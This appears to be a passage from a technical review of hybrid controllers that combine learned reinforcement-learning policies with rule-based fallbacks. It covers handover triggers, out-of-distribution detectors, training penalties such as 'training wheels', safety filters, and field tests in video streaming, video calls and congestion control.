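The means also need caution, because the rescaling divides by the gap between the scores of the rule and random choice. Suppose the rule scores 1.0 and a policy scores 0.4. The policy's rescaled score is 0.7 if random choice scores −1.0, but −5 if random choice scores 0.9. A few test sets where random choice nearly matches the rule can therefore dominate an average over 30 pairs. Agent disagreement had a good median, which suggests that a few very bad pairs caused its poor mean. The study was also small, with one learned policy, one rule, one video and mostly artificial networks, and it presents its findings as preliminary.

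### Choosing a threshold

A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but more missed failures. How much each error hurts performance depends on the gap between the policy and the rule. *ReForge* (He and Liu, 2026) gives current figures for Pensieve, trained on five sets of 3G recordings and tested on those networks and four others. The table shows average scores per chunk.

| Network | Pensieve | Buffer-based rule |
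|---|---|---|
| 3G, as in training | 1.58 | 1.12 |
| 4G | 2.29 | 2.26 |
| 5G | 1.18 | 3.67 |
| Wi-Fi | 1.77 | 1.33 |
| 3G in Norway | −0.47 | −0.42 |

This example uses the familiar 3G networks and the 5G network, and assumes that a trigger judges each viewing session once. The penalty is 0.46 for a false alarm and 2.49 for a missed failure. The error rates below are invented for illustration.

| Threshold | False alarms on 3G | Missed 5G sessions | Score on 3G | Score on 5G |
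|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 20% | 5% | 1.49 | 3.55 |
| Middle | 5% | 20% | 1.56 | 3.17 |
| High | 1% | 50% | 1.58 | 2.43 |

The low threshold gives the best average if more than about 16% of sessions are on 5G, and the high threshold does if fewer than about 2% are. An operator therefore has to estimate how common unfamiliar conditions will be, and data from familiar conditions contains no information about that.

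Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, imitated unfamiliar conditions by training a weak copy of the policy on only a few of the training tasks, so that it did badly on the rest. They then tuned the trigger to hand over from the weak copy to the original policy, which acted as the expert. Triggers tuned this way collectively beat untuned ones in 14 of 19 simulated environments. Tuning them on the real test conditions instead made little difference in most cases.

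### Unfamiliar networks where Pensieve still works

Pensieve beat the buffer-based rule on Wi-Fi without training on it, so a perfect novelty detector would have handed over control there and lost 0.44 per chunk. *When Does Deep RL Beat Calibrated Baselines?* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a policy that decides how many copies of a service to run. The policy trained on randomly varying demand, then faced five demand patterns that were new to it and needed help with two. It averaged 13.7 violations under bursty demand and 19.1 under sudden spikes, but missed no service targets when demand was constant, periodic or steadily rising.

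The quality of the rule matters as much as the trigger. FDASH, a hand-written controller, scored highest of any single policy on He and Liu's 5G network, at 4.03, but scored −13.48 on Wi-Fi. RobustMPC, which plans several chunks ahead from a cautious forecast of network speed, beat both Pensieve and the buffer-based rule on 4G, 5G and Wi-Fi. Replacing the fallback might therefore have helped more on those networks than improving the trigger.

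He and Liu's own system chooses among five policies, three learned and two hand-written, using a short list of IF-THEN conditions on recent network speed and buffer level. A language model first wrote the list from the 3G data alone, and that version averaged 1.43 over all nine networks, below RobustMPC's 1.66. The language model then revised the list each time a new network arrived, using 16 recorded sessions. The system adopted a revision only if simulations showed a better average and no network more than 0.01 below its previous best. The average rose to 1.79, close to the 1.86 from picking the best of the five policies for each network. Switching conditions can thus become outdated, as learned policies can, but they are much easier to correct.

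### What newer detectors can and can't recognize

Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025), in *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, separate two problems that "out of distribution" can refer to. A policy may reach a state it rarely saw in training, or the environment may respond differently to its actions even though every state looks normal. For a scheduler, the first could be an unusually long queue, and the second could be a slower network between machines, which makes the same placement delay jobs more. Prashant and colleagues point out that measuring uncertainty about values can fail to reveal changes in how the environment responds. Their detector learns which state usually follows each action and raises an alarm when the next state is too surprising.

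They set the alarm threshold from a sorted list of errors on training data and present this as a guarantee of detection. But the list contains only familiar data, so it can control only how often the detector flags familiar events. How often the detector catches unfamiliar events depends on how much they differ from the training data.

Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared 15 detectors on six simulated control tasks and games, with ten separately trained policies for each. They introduced faults such as noisy sensors and stuck motors partway through a run. They then measured how often each detector rated a moment with a fault as more abnormal than the same moment in a matching run without one, so guessing gives 0.5. Their own detector, which also learns what should follow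 each action, scored 0.958. Disagreement among several networks that predict the next state scored 0.864, and a simple distance from the training states scored 0.827. The disagreement result doesn't contradict Rotman and colleagues' finding, which was about agents that choose actions, not networks that predict states.

Comparing runs at the same moment matters because a detector's score can drift during an ordinary run. When Mittag and colleagues compared late moments with early ones in fault-free runs, eight of the 15 detectors appeared to detect a fault.

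They also found that averaging over the last 20 steps, instead of using only the latest, raised their detector's score from 0.929 to 0.969 for faults of medium severity, but alarms came after 6.2 steps instead of 2.2. False alarms were still common. With a threshold that caught 95% of the moments with a fault, the detector flagged 12.8% of normal ones, and the predictor ensemble flagged 34.5%. If 1% of moments have a fault, then out of 10,000 moments the better detector raises 95 correct alarms and about 1,270 false ones. A scheduler that switched to the rule at every alarm would therefore do so mostly in normal moments. Mittag and colleagues tested detection only, with no fallback, so they did not measure how these false alarms would affect scheduling.

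Danesh and colleagues measured the result of handing control to an expert, and penalized each step the expert controlled. They compared 23 methods, and none came first in more than three of the 19 environments. Handing over at random, with a tuned probability, beat more elaborate triggers in several environments. Thresholds on the policy's own confidence, such as the probability of its preferred action, did better than a neural novelty detector in 10 of the 19. This gives some support to using RL-Hybrid's output probabilities as a trigger.

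This weakens the case for novelty detection as a general choice, though the two experiments differ. Rotman and colleagues' fallback carried no penalty for use, so handing over too often only gave up Pensieve's advantage. Also, in most of Danesh and colleagues' environments (14), the expert was another learned policy rather than a simple rule, and it was trained on the test tasks themselves. With an expert that strong, almost any handover helps, which may be why random handovers did so well.

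### Triggers that predict bad outcomes

A trigger can also look for situations, familiar or not, in which the policy is likely to fail. REGUARD bases its trigger on failures that its search has already found. For Pensieve, its conditions set a lowest and a highest acceptable bitrate for the current state. If Pensieve's choice falls outside that range, the system uses Pensieve's highest-rated bitrate within the range. The first round of conditions removed 85% of the gap to the reference policies in the worst cases found, and 75% on randomly generated networks, without harming performance on normal networks. The approach depends on the search finding the important failures before users encounter them.

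Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, combine a prediction of failure with a measure of uncertainty. Their system protects a robot while it learns by trial and error. Before each action, a network called the safety critic estimates the risk that the action will lead to an unsafe event, such as pressing too hard. The critic outputs four numbers, m, ν, α and β, from which the system computes

risk = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), uncertainty = β / (ν · (α − 1))

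ν measures how much evidence supports the estimate. In a task where the robot plugs in a USB connector, the system overrides any action with a risk of at least 0.65 or an uncertainty of at least 0.45. If m = 0, the risk is 0.5. With α = 3 and β = 1, the uncertainty is 0.05 when ν = 10, so the action goes ahead. When ν = 1, the uncertainty is 0.5, so the system overrides the action even though the predicted risk is the same.

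Shithil and Liu trained each method on a real robot arm in three sessions of three hours. The table shows unsafe events per session and how often the finished policy completed the task.

| Method | Unsafe events | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No override | 56 | 71% |
| Override on predicted risk only | 32 | 66% |
| Override on risk or uncertainty | 15 | 83% |

Across this task and two simulated ones, the combined trigger led to 23.5% fewer unsafe events than risk alone and 31.1% fewer than uncertainty alone. The thresholds came from 50 successful and 50 failed runs, so unlike Rotman and colleagues' triggers, this one requires examples of failure. Raising or lowering both thresholds by 20% changed the success rate by less than 9% on every task.

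SEVI hands control to a second neural network rather than a rule. This recovery policy learned from 200 examples of a person steering the robot away from trouble in the USB task. The critic checks the task policy's actions but not the recovery policy's, and the recovery policy may also be unreliable in unfamiliar situations. In USB tests with unfamiliar objects and cable layouts, the critic recognized only 57% of the runs that turned out unsafe, though it correctly passed 91% of the safe ones. Shithil and Liu offer no formal guarantee, and they note that control can switch back and forth repeatedly early in training, which might be reduced by making the recovery policy keep control for a minimum time.

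## Experiments on training a policy alongside a rule

In SEVI, a robot learned its task while a recovery policy could take over from it. RL-Hybrid trained its network without the greedy rule and added the rule afterwards. A scheduler that has to keep learning on a live system needs a fallback during training, because a policy that is still exploring can fill queues faster than the servers empty them. But a rule that takes over during training also changes what the policy learns.

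When a rule overrides the policy during training, the algorithm can credit the result to the wrong action. Suppose the policy chooses to send a request to an overloaded server, but the rule sends it to an idle one and the request finishes quickly. Crediting this result to the policy's choice makes a bad decision more likely. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends training the value function on the action that the system carried out. This isn't enough for on-policy methods such as DeepRM's, which improve a policy using actions that the policy itself chose. They have to discard the rule's data, so if the rule is in control half of the time, they lose half of the experience.

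The policy also explores less, because it never observes the outcomes of actions the rule blocks. It may come to depend on the rule, either by leaving difficult situations to it or by learning to trigger it.

### A load balancer with training wheels

*Towards Safe Online Reinforcement Learning in Computer Systems* (Mao, Schwarzkopf and colleagues, 2019) describes how a policy can learn to trigger its own fallback, and a way to prevent this. The example is a load balancer, which sends each incoming request to one of several servers that hold the same data. If a request takes too long, the load balancer can hedge, meaning it sends a copy to a second server and uses whichever answer arrives first. Hedging helps when one server is slow, but the copies add work and can overload the servers under heavy load.

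The policy observes the length of every queue and which servers already have the request. It picks a server and one of seven waiting times before a copy is sent there. The fallback sends each request to the shortest queue and never sends copies. It takes over when any queue reaches 100 requests and keeps control until all queues are empty. As long as demand stays below the servers' total capacity, the fallback will eventually empty the queues.

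Training minimizes

Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) · Mᵢ + β · Σ (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) · Fᵢ

where tᵢ is the time of decision i, Mᵢ is the number of unfinished requests, and Fᵢ is 1 while the rule is in control and 0 otherwise. The first sum adds up the time that requests spend in the system, and the second charges the policy for time under the rule. Mao and colleagues set β to 500, so a second under the rule costs as much as 500 additional requests waiting for that second.

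An example with invented numbers shows why the second sum is necessary. Suppose an untrained policy lets 600 requests pile up across the ten queues, while the rule keeps the number at 200. Without the penalty, the policy can lower its cost from 600 to 200 per second by overfilling one queue, so training makes that more likely. A good policy might keep only 50 requests waiting, but to find it the learner would have to give up the rule's help and do worse for a while. With β = 500, the cost under the rule rises to 700 per second, so overfilling a queue no longer lowers the policy's cost. The penalty has to exceed the gap between the untrained policy and the rule, so 500 would be too low if the untrained policy let 900 requests pile up.

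Mao and colleagues call the design "training wheels", after the bicycle wheels that touch the ground less often as a child improves. The algorithm also uses the rule's takeovers to control exploration. If the rule has to step in after 500,000 decisions without a takeover, the workload has probably changed, so the algorithm makes the policy's choices more random. It then phases out the added randomness over up to 100,000 decisions.

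In a simulation of ten servers with different speeds, the workload changed abruptly three times. The share of small requests rose, then the number of requests doubled, and finally the servers swapped speeds. After each change, the policy soon drove a queue past 100, the rule took over, and the policy gradually adapted. Queues could keep growing past the trigger of 100, but the longest stayed below 300. Response times stayed below the target of 100 milliseconds, apart from rare exceptions early in training. Without the rule, the same learner collapsed within the first 1% of the run because it sent too many copies of requests and its queues grew without limit.

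After adapting, the policy's response times were 9.8% and 11.5% lower than those of the best fixed heuristic on two of the workloads. The policy could choose among seven waiting times, while the fixed heuristics could use only the shortest or the longest, 5 or 50 milliseconds. A heuristic with an intermediate setting might have come closer to the policy's response times.

### The theorem behind training wheels

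Mao and colleagues also prove that their safety mechanism need not rule out the best policy. Their theorem is about a stricter version of the problem, in which a system that enters a forbidden state stays there forever and receives a reward of minus infinity. If the best policy for the original problem never enters a forbidden state, it is also the best policy for the stricter version.

In the proof, a state is doomed if every available action carries some risk of eventually reaching a forbidden state, and all doomed states are worth minus infinity. From any other state, the best policy earns the same total reward in both versions because it never reaches the part that changed. No other action can improve on it, because each one either risks reaching a doomed state, and is then worth minus infinity, or leads to states where the best policy was already at least as good.

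The theorem's premise is hard to meet in the load balancer. Requests arrive at random, so a large enough burst can push some queue past 100 whatever the scheduler does. Under a strict reading, every state is therefore doomed, and the theorem does not apply to the tested system. It is better read as a result about policies that practically never overfill a queue.

The theorem also doesn't help when the best policy would enter forbidden states. Suppose a bold policy averages 40 unfinished requests 99% of the time. In the other 1%, it has overfilled a queue and the rule is handling 200 requests. Its overall average is 41.6, while a cautious policy that never triggers the rule averages 50. The bold policy has the better response time, but an infinite penalty forces the learner to choose the cautious one, which is 20% worse.

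The real system uses a finite penalty, β, whose size determines whether the bold policy does better. It does at β = 500, where its cost is 46.6, but not at β = 1,000, where its cost rises to 51.6. By choosing β, the designer therefore decides how much performance to give up to avoid triggering the rule, even though the theorem seems to make that choice unnecessary.

If the penalty is finite, a policy can also trigger the rule on purpose. The policy could wait at most 50 milliseconds before sending a copy, so unlike the rule, it could not turn hedging off. Under very heavy load, overfilling a queue to trigger the rule could be its only way to stop the copies. The simplest remedy is to let the policy take every action available to the rule.

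### Safeguards on production workloads

In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Time-Varying Systems*, Hamadanian, Schwarzkopf and colleagues (2022) trained a policy to choose how long to wait before sending out a copy of a job, which is called hedging. The policy can wait 3 to 300 milliseconds or never send a copy, and a shortest-queue rule always picks the server. They simulated ten servers with job sizes and arrival rates recorded on a company's web cluster. A safeguard turns hedging off when any queue exceeds 50 jobs and returns control to the policy once every queue is below 3. Waiting for all ten queues to empty would keep the policy off for longer on a busy system, where they are rarely all empty at once.

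Without the safeguard, latency during training could be ten times as high as the worst latency with it. In some runs the policy never learned, and queues grew beyond tens of thousands of jobs. Hamadanian and colleagues explain this as a feedback loop. Once queues are long enough, every job takes more than 300 milliseconds, so every job gets a copy unless the policy turns hedging off. Until the policy learns to do that, the queues keep growing and the system keeps reaching states the policy has never seen. The system doesn't stay in any of these states long enough for the policy to learn how to recover. Here the safeguard makes learning possible by returning the system to familiar states.

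A network with a safeguard can still forget what it has learned. Training on a new workload overwrites what it learned on earlier ones, so it would have to repeat the random exploration and the takeovers by the fallback rule each time an old workload returned. Hamadanian and colleagues therefore trained a separate policy for each type of workload, so that each policy explores only once. A classifier uses arrival rates and job sizes to decide which policy acts. On a slowly changing recorded workload, this reduced latency by 22% on average compared with a single network that also had the safeguard. Performance did not suffer even when the classifier was wrong 10% of the time.

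### When the rule slows learning

Xia, Li and Jiang (2024) argue in *Loss-tolerant neural video codec aware congestion control for real time video communication* that safeguards interrupt learning. Their example is OnRL, a learned controller that sets how fast a video call sends data. OnRL switches to a rule when delays become too irregular and penalizes the policy for each switch.

When OnRL was trained in simulation on one network, it switched to the rule 160 times in the first 30 seconds, and the rule was in control for 8 of those seconds. On-policy training had to discard the data from that time, over a quarter of the total. The policy also tried a narrower range of actions. It spent more than 70% of its time on actions that raise the sending rate, whereas a policy trained without the rule divided its time evenly between raising and lowering it, presumably because the rule made most of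 the reductions.

A third effect appears only when conditions change. On a network with long queues, overloading causes delays, which trigger the rule before any data is lost. A network with short queues drops data without much delay, so the delay-based rule stays inactive and the policy encounters losses that did not occur in training.

Xia and colleagues varied the sensitivity of the safeguard on a single network. A more sensitive safeguard gave users better quality during training but made training take longer, which is the most direct evidence for their objection. Their other result, that a controller without a safeguard trained 41% faster, is much weaker evidence because that controller also had a different reward, a different set of actions, and a neural video format that can still show a picture when part of the data is missing. It trained about 41% faster than Aurora too, a learned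 controller with no rule, so removing the rule can't explain the whole difference.

The contrast with Hamadanian and colleagues' result probably comes from how long mistakes last. A network link has a limited buffer, and the damage from briefly sending too fast soon ends. But a server queue can grow without limit, and each bad decision makes the next state worse. A fallback during training helps most in systems of the second kind, such as a cluster with a queue of waiting jobs. Xia and colleagues made mistakes less harmful, and a cluster could partly do the same by letting a policy explore on a small share of its machines.

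### Overriding only when the fallback is safer

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) introduces SAILR, a method that overrides the policy less often. Before each action, SAILR estimates the risk of ending in an unsafe state if the system takes the policy's proposed action and then follows the fallback, and the risk if the fallback acts immediately. It overrides the policy only if the first risk exceeds the second by more than a threshold η.

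With η = 0.05, SAILR blocks an action with a 12% risk if the fallback's risk is 1%, but allows an action with a 30% risk if the fallback's risk is 28%. A trigger based only on the action's own risk might override the second action, although the fallback would hardly be safer and the learner would lose a chance to practise.

The training data treats an override as the end of the run, with a reward of −1. The policy therefore gets no credit for anything the fallback does afterwards. If training finds a policy within ε of the best possible result on this modified problem, that policy falls short of the best policy for the original task by at most

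2 / (1 − γ) · P + ε

γ is a number just below 1 that makes later rewards count less, and P is the probability that the best policy would trigger an override, also with less weight on later steps. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so with γ = 0.99 a policy can earn at most 100 in total. If P is 2%, the loss due to overrides is at most 4. If P is 0, overrides cause no loss, which matches Mao and colleagues' theorem. If P is 50%, the bound is 100, which is uninformative because no policy can lose more than that. Unlike Mao and colleagues' theorem, this result needs no infinite penalty and still gives a useful bound when the best policy would occasionally trigger the fallback.

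The proof requires that whenever the system blocks an action, at least one other action is allowed in the same state. SAILR's trigger meets this condition because the least risky action is at least as safe as the fallback's choice. A trigger like the one in training wheels does not, because once a queue has reached 100 the rule overrides every action. A finite penalty may then be too weak. Suppose one route earns a reward of 3 and then reaches a state where the system blocks everything, with a penalty of 1, while a safe route earns 1.5. The best policy takes the first route and lets the fallback handle the rest. A larger penalty would prevent this, but a large enough reward on the first route would outweigh that penalty too.

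In simulated robot tasks, SAILR caused far fewer safety violations during training than standard safe-learning methods. Wagener and colleagues then ran the trained policies without the fallback. In one task, a running robot had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. A simple trigger based on the predicted height prevented all violations during training, but the finished policy was consistently unsafe without the fallback. Wagener and colleagues think this trigger probably left some states with no allowed action. Triggers that planned several steps ahead produced policies that stayed safe without the fallback.

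### Policies that depend on their fallback

Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, measured this dependence on a simulated robot that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. During training, a filter could change an unsafe movement by the smallest amount that made it safe. They also tried reward shaping, which here meant guiding learning by adding a term to the reward that penalizes proposed movements the filter would correct. The table shows how often the finished policies reached the goal in 1,000 random test layouts, with and without the filter running.

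| Training | Success with filter | Success without filter |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for collisions only | not tested | 51.4% |
| Filter | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Reward shaping | not tested | 91.9% |
| Filter and reward shaping | 99.0% | 92.7% |

When the filter was removed, the policy trained only with it did worse than a policy trained without one. The filter had corrected every mistake, so the policy had no collisions during training. Phan and colleagues similarly trained pendulum networks only on corrected actions.

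Reward shaping removed most of this dependence. Part of the penalty has the form e^(−d²/σ²) − 1, where d is the size of the correction and σ is 0.5. This term is about −0.04 for a correction of 0.1, −0.63 for 0.5 and −0.98 for 1. The policy thus learns how far its proposal was from acceptable, whereas β in training wheels is the same however badly the policy behaved. A scheduler that has no measure of distance between jobs could instead scale the penalty by the estimated delay that the rule's correction saved.

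Training with both the filter and reward shaping gave only 0.8 percentage points more success than reward shaping alone when the policy ran without the filter. That difference is within chance variation for 1,000 tests. With noise added to the robot's movements, the difference was about four points (91.7% against 87.6%). The filter helped more clearly during training, which was faster than ordinary training and kept the robot safe throughout.

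Yang and colleagues wanted to remove the filter because humanoid robots have noisy sensors and little computing power. Their combined method let a real humanoid avoid obstacles and climb stairs without the filter. But even their best policy lost about six percentage points without it, so it makes sense to keep a reliable filter if running it takes little computation.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a filter that stays on need not reduce long-run performance. The proof treats the filter as part of the environment, so the learner faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. An algorithm that would find the best policy without a filter therefore also finds the best safe policy with one. The theorem assumes a perfect filter, which intervenes only if an action would take the system out of the largest possible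 safe set, and the same filter must keep running after training.

Approximate filters were tested on a simulated car with two tasks and five training runs each. A filter that simulated the fallback's next steps before allowing an action prevented all violations. The filtered policies performed at least as well as an unfiltered learner and a standard safe-learning method. A perfect filter can't be built for a cluster's queue, because the queue has no reliable safe set. A threshold like 100 queued requests is stricter than necessary, and the theorem doesn't cover the performance lost to unnecessary takeovers by the fallback.

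Oh and colleagues add no penalty for interventions, and neither does *FAITH* (2026), a method that trains a robot's task policy behind a learned filter. This seems to contradict Mao and colleagues, who consider the penalty essential. The likely explanation is that some fallbacks help with the task and others don't. A car that brakes to avoid a wall makes no progress towards its goal, so a learner gains nothing by triggering the filter. But a shortest-queue rule schedules quite well, so an untrained policy gains by triggering it. Scheduler designers therefore need the penalty more than robot designers do.

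FAITH also wastes less data because its safety components learn from stored experience, including the dangerous moments from early in training. Its task policy learns only from new experience.

Not every policy trained with a filter becomes dependent on it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a learned planner for a drifting car trained faster with a filter than without one. The filter changed the planner's output heavily at first and less as training went on. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) reports that robots trained and deployed with the same filter learned tactics that avoided unnecessary overrides.

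Depending on the greedy rule would do RL-Hybrid little harm. The rule takes almost no computing power, so there is little reason to remove it after training, although the network would need retraining if the operator replaced the rule.

### The rule as a teacher

When a rule serves only as a teacher, the simplest method is imitation, or behavioural cloning. The rule runs first and its decisions are recorded. Training then minimizes the average of −log π(s, a) over the recorded decisions. The loss for a decision is 0.69 if the network gives the rule's action a probability of 50%, and 0.11 if it gives it 90%. Reinforcement learning then continues from the trained network.

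*TempoNet* (2026) tested imitation for a scheduler that assigns tasks with deadlines to processors. The recorded decisions it imitates can come from a rule such as earliest deadline first, or from an earlier version of the network. In a simulation with eight processor cores and 600 tasks from an industrial workload, the network that started from imitation met 85% of deadlines after about 51 training episodes, half as many as a network trained from scratch needed. Both ended at about the same level, 89.5% for the imitating network, so imitation shortened training but did not produce a better scheduler. In the power-plant study, *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, starting from imitation also led to a better final policy.

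Imitation does not protect a live system, because the network may act badly as soon as it explores beyond the rule's decisions, and the records contain few of the states that follow such mistakes. Hamadanian and colleagues addressed this in a second experiment, on video streaming, by handing over control gradually. At first the learner chose the video quality only when the player's buffer was nearly full, and a buffer-based rule decided the rest. The buffer level at which the learner took over started at no more than 20 seconds of video and fell to zero over 2,000 rounds of training, after which the learner made every choice.

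This kept early mistakes harmless but biased the data, because the learner practised only with full buffers. To correct this, whenever the learner took over, the system gave it a false buffer level, picked at random between zero and the real one, and calculated its observations from there. Suppose the real buffer holds 18 seconds, the false one holds 4, and the next four-second chunk takes 6 seconds to download. The real buffer drops to 16 seconds and the viewer's video plays without interruption, but the learner observes a two-second freeze and gets the corresponding penalty.

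At first, an unprotected learner froze playback for about as long as the video lasted. The learner that was given control gradually avoided this and performed just as well in the end. Without the false readings, it would have reached full control before it had experienced a nearly empty buffer.

This method works because a player's buffer follows a one-line formula, so the system can calculate what would have happened at a lower buffer level. A cluster scheduler would have to invent waiting jobs and simulate how they compete for machines, so the learner's experience of long queues would be only as realistic as that simulation.

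## Field tests on live video and network traffic

Hybrids of a learned policy and a rule have had their largest tests on real users in live video. The controller in a video call sets how much data to send instead of assigning jobs to machines, but it faces a tradeoff like a scheduler's. Sending too much builds up a queue in the network, and sending too little leaves capacity unused. A streaming player can store many seconds of video to cover a mistake. But as Xiao, Yan and colleagues point out in *From Ember to Blaze* (2023), a call has almost no buffer because its delay has to stay around 200 milliseconds.

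The rule in most of these hybrids is Google Congestion Control (GCC), part of WebRTC, the open-source software behind many video-call services. GCC estimates the available bandwidth from packet delay and loss, and changes the bitrate in fixed steps. For example, *Mowgli*, by Agarwal, Pan and colleagues, reports that GCC raises the bitrate by 5% while less than 2% of packets are lost, and cuts it by 15% in its "decrease" state. In two of the paper's recordings, GCC took three seconds to follow a sudden drop in bandwidth and 40 seconds to follow a rise. A learned policy could react faster.

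### Switching: how OnRL detects trouble

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2020) built the video-call controller *OnRL* into Taobao Live, the live-video service of the Chinese company Alibaba. This is the controller that Xia and colleagues criticized because its safeguard interrupts learning. About every 50 milliseconds, a learned policy reads the recent loss, delay and throughput and picks one of 25 bitrates between 0.1 and 2.5 megabits per second. The policy keeps learning during calls. Once a day, a server averages all users' policy networks into a common one, so new users don't start with an untrained policy.

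A detector decides whether the policy or GCC is in control. For each packet i it computes

Δdᵢ = (aᵢ − aᵢ₋₁) − (sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁)

where s is the time a packet left and a the time it arrived. If two packets leave 20 milliseconds apart and arrive 26 milliseconds apart, the result is 6, which suggests that a queue is growing. The detector adds up the recent results with weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, starting with the latest. For results of 6, 4 and 2, the sum D is 3 + 1 + 0.25 = 4.25. When D exceeds a threshold γ, GCC takes over and lowers the bitrate. When delay is no longer rising, the policy resumes.

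OnRL's detector responds to queue growth rather than queue length, so it can return control to the learned policy while packets are still waiting. Training wheels, the load-balancer safeguard, kept the rule-based policy running until every queue was empty.

The threshold also moves. After each measurement it becomes

γ + k · (|D| − γ)

with a constant k, so it falls on a calm connection and rises on a jittery one. Because the formula uses the size of D and ignores its sign, a queue that drains quickly raises the threshold too. Just after GCC has rescued the call, the detector is less sensitive than before. This prevents some needless switching, but it also gives more freedom to a policy that has just misjudged the network.

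OnRL penalizes a switch to GCC by increasing the weight of the delay term in the reward. The weight is normally 10, and a switch multiplies it by 2^(latency/10). Zhang and colleagues don't give the unit of latency. If it is milliseconds, a latency of 50 multiplies the weight by 32 and a latency of 100 by about 1,000. Unlike the penalty in training wheels, which depends on how long the rule is in charge, OnRL's depends on how much delay the policy caused.

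Taobao Live did not allow the team to test individual modules on its users, so they tested the fallback in a laboratory, replaying the same hour of network conditions with and without it. With the fallback, the stall rate fell from 2.30% to 0.99% and packet loss from 5.05% to 1.84%, while throughput fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.93 megabits per second. The system switched to GCC 17 times, for a total of 28 seconds, or about 0.8% of the hour.

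If the stall rate counts seconds, the fallback avoided about 47 seconds of stalls using only 28 seconds of GCC. A single overshoot can disturb a call long after it happens, so a brief takeover may prevent a longer stall. The penalty may also have made the policy more cautious. The experiment removed the takeovers and the penalty together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

Seven of the 17 takeovers came in a burst around the tenth minute. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the policy needs GCC mostly early in learning. That may be right, but poor conditions in the recorded network at that point would produce the same pattern, and they report only one run of each version.

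### A month on Taobao Live

The field test of OnRL lasted a month and covered 151 users and 543 hours of video. Every session began with ten minutes of GCC, the service's standard controller, and then switched to OnRL. Packet loss fell by 23.5% and the stall rate by 14.22%, while throughput stayed almost the same (1.46 against 1.48 megabits per second). The table breaks down the stall rates.

| Sessions | GCC | OnRL |
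|---|---|---|
| All | 2.04% | 1.75% |
| On 4G | 2.14% | 0.67% |
| On Wi-Fi | 2.05% | 2.13% |
| Networks with varying speed | 8.23% | 2.27% |
| Networks with stable speed | 0.14% | 1.13% |

The whole improvement came from 4G, which made up about a quarter of the recordings. On Wi-Fi, OnRL was slightly worse than GCC. On stable networks it stalled eight times as often, probably because it keeps trying higher bitrates even when there is nothing to gain. The last two rows need some caution, because Zhang and colleagues class 37% of the recordings as varying, and with that share GCC's overall rate would be about 3.1% instead of 2.04%. The direction is still the same as for 4G and Wi-Fi. OnRL's detector can't correct the weakness on stable networks, because it reacts to rising delay and can't recognize a network on which GCC would do better from the start.

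The order of the two controllers is a bigger problem. GCC always ran for the first ten minutes, including the start of the call, when the connection speed is still unknown, so OnRL ran only in sessions that lasted longer than ten minutes. If people on bad connections tended to give up early, their stalls counted only against GCC. Choosing the starting controller at random would have removed most of this bias.

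In Taobao Live, a "stall" also means that a packet's round trip took more than 300 milliseconds, so the field test measured network delay, not frozen pictures. The laboratory test defined a stall as a frame rate below 12 frames per second, so its 56.9% reduction is not directly comparable with the field test's 14.22%.

### Tuning: Orca and HRCC

A learned policy can also adjust a rule that runs all the time. Abbasloo, Yen and Chao presented Orca, a system of this kind for ordinary internet traffic, in 2020. A classic congestion-control algorithm reacts to the network from moment to moment, and a learned policy periodically adjusts its sending rate. Agarwal and colleagues class Orca among the systems that learn online, by acting and observing the result.

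*A Hybrid Receiver-side Congestion Control Scheme for Web Real-time Communication* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents HRCC, which combines a rule with a learned policy to estimate bandwidth for video calls. The rule, adapted from GCC, makes one estimate from delay and another from loss, and uses the lower of the two. The delay-based estimate rises slowly but drops sharply when delay grows. At fixed intervals, the learned policy corrects the rule's estimate. Its input covers the last ten intervals and includes the rule's estimates, the most recent estimate that overloaded the network and the time since that overload.

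Wang and colleagues compared HRCC with its rule alone and with a purely learned controller, a comparison that OnRL's field trial lacks. They trained on 700 simulated networks with speeds up to 2.6 megabits per second and tested on 100 others with speeds up to 7 megabits per second.

| Controller | Bandwidth used | Average queueing delay | Packet loss | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRCC | 78.9% | 40.5 ms | 1.5% | 58.6 |
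| Rule alone | 67.9% | 17.2 ms | 1.4% | 57.7 |
| Learned policy alone | 75.7% | 263.2 ms | 7.4% | 53.8 |

The learned policy alone did badly because its mistakes compound. It multiplies its own last estimate by a factor between 0.5 and 2, so three wrong factors of 1.5 in a row more than triple the estimate. In HRCC, the rule can cut the rate between corrections.

HRCC's advantage over the rule is much smaller and depends on the scoring. All three overall scores match the formula 0.2 · (delay score) + 0.3 · (loss score) + 0.2 · (bandwidth used). HRCC scored 11 points higher than the rule on bandwidth and 6.3 lower on delay, for a net gain of 0.9 in the overall score. The rule alone would have tied if delay had counted about 1.7 times as much as bandwidth. That weighting is not extreme for a conversation, where delay makes people talk over each other. In *Combining Heuristic and Reinforcement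 Learning*, Jiang, Gong and Jin (2025) also combine a heuristic with a learner at the receiving end, aiming for both low delay and high throughput.

### Blending: Loki

*Loki* (2021), by several members of the OnRL team, addresses the problem that learned controllers do well on average but occasionally fail catastrophically. The researchers first train a neural network to reproduce the rule's decisions. They do this because the rule outputs only a bitrate, and two bitrates can be combined in few ways other than averaging them or choosing one. The network also produces intermediate numbers, called features, that describe the situation. A learned policy computes its own features from the same call, and a fusion mechanism with learned weights, known as attention, merges both sets into one decision.

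This design has no trigger that hands control to the rule, so there is no fallback rate to report. It also loses the main advantage of a fallback, which is a decision procedure that does not depend on training. Its copy of the rule is a trained network and may behave differently from the original on an unfamiliar connection.

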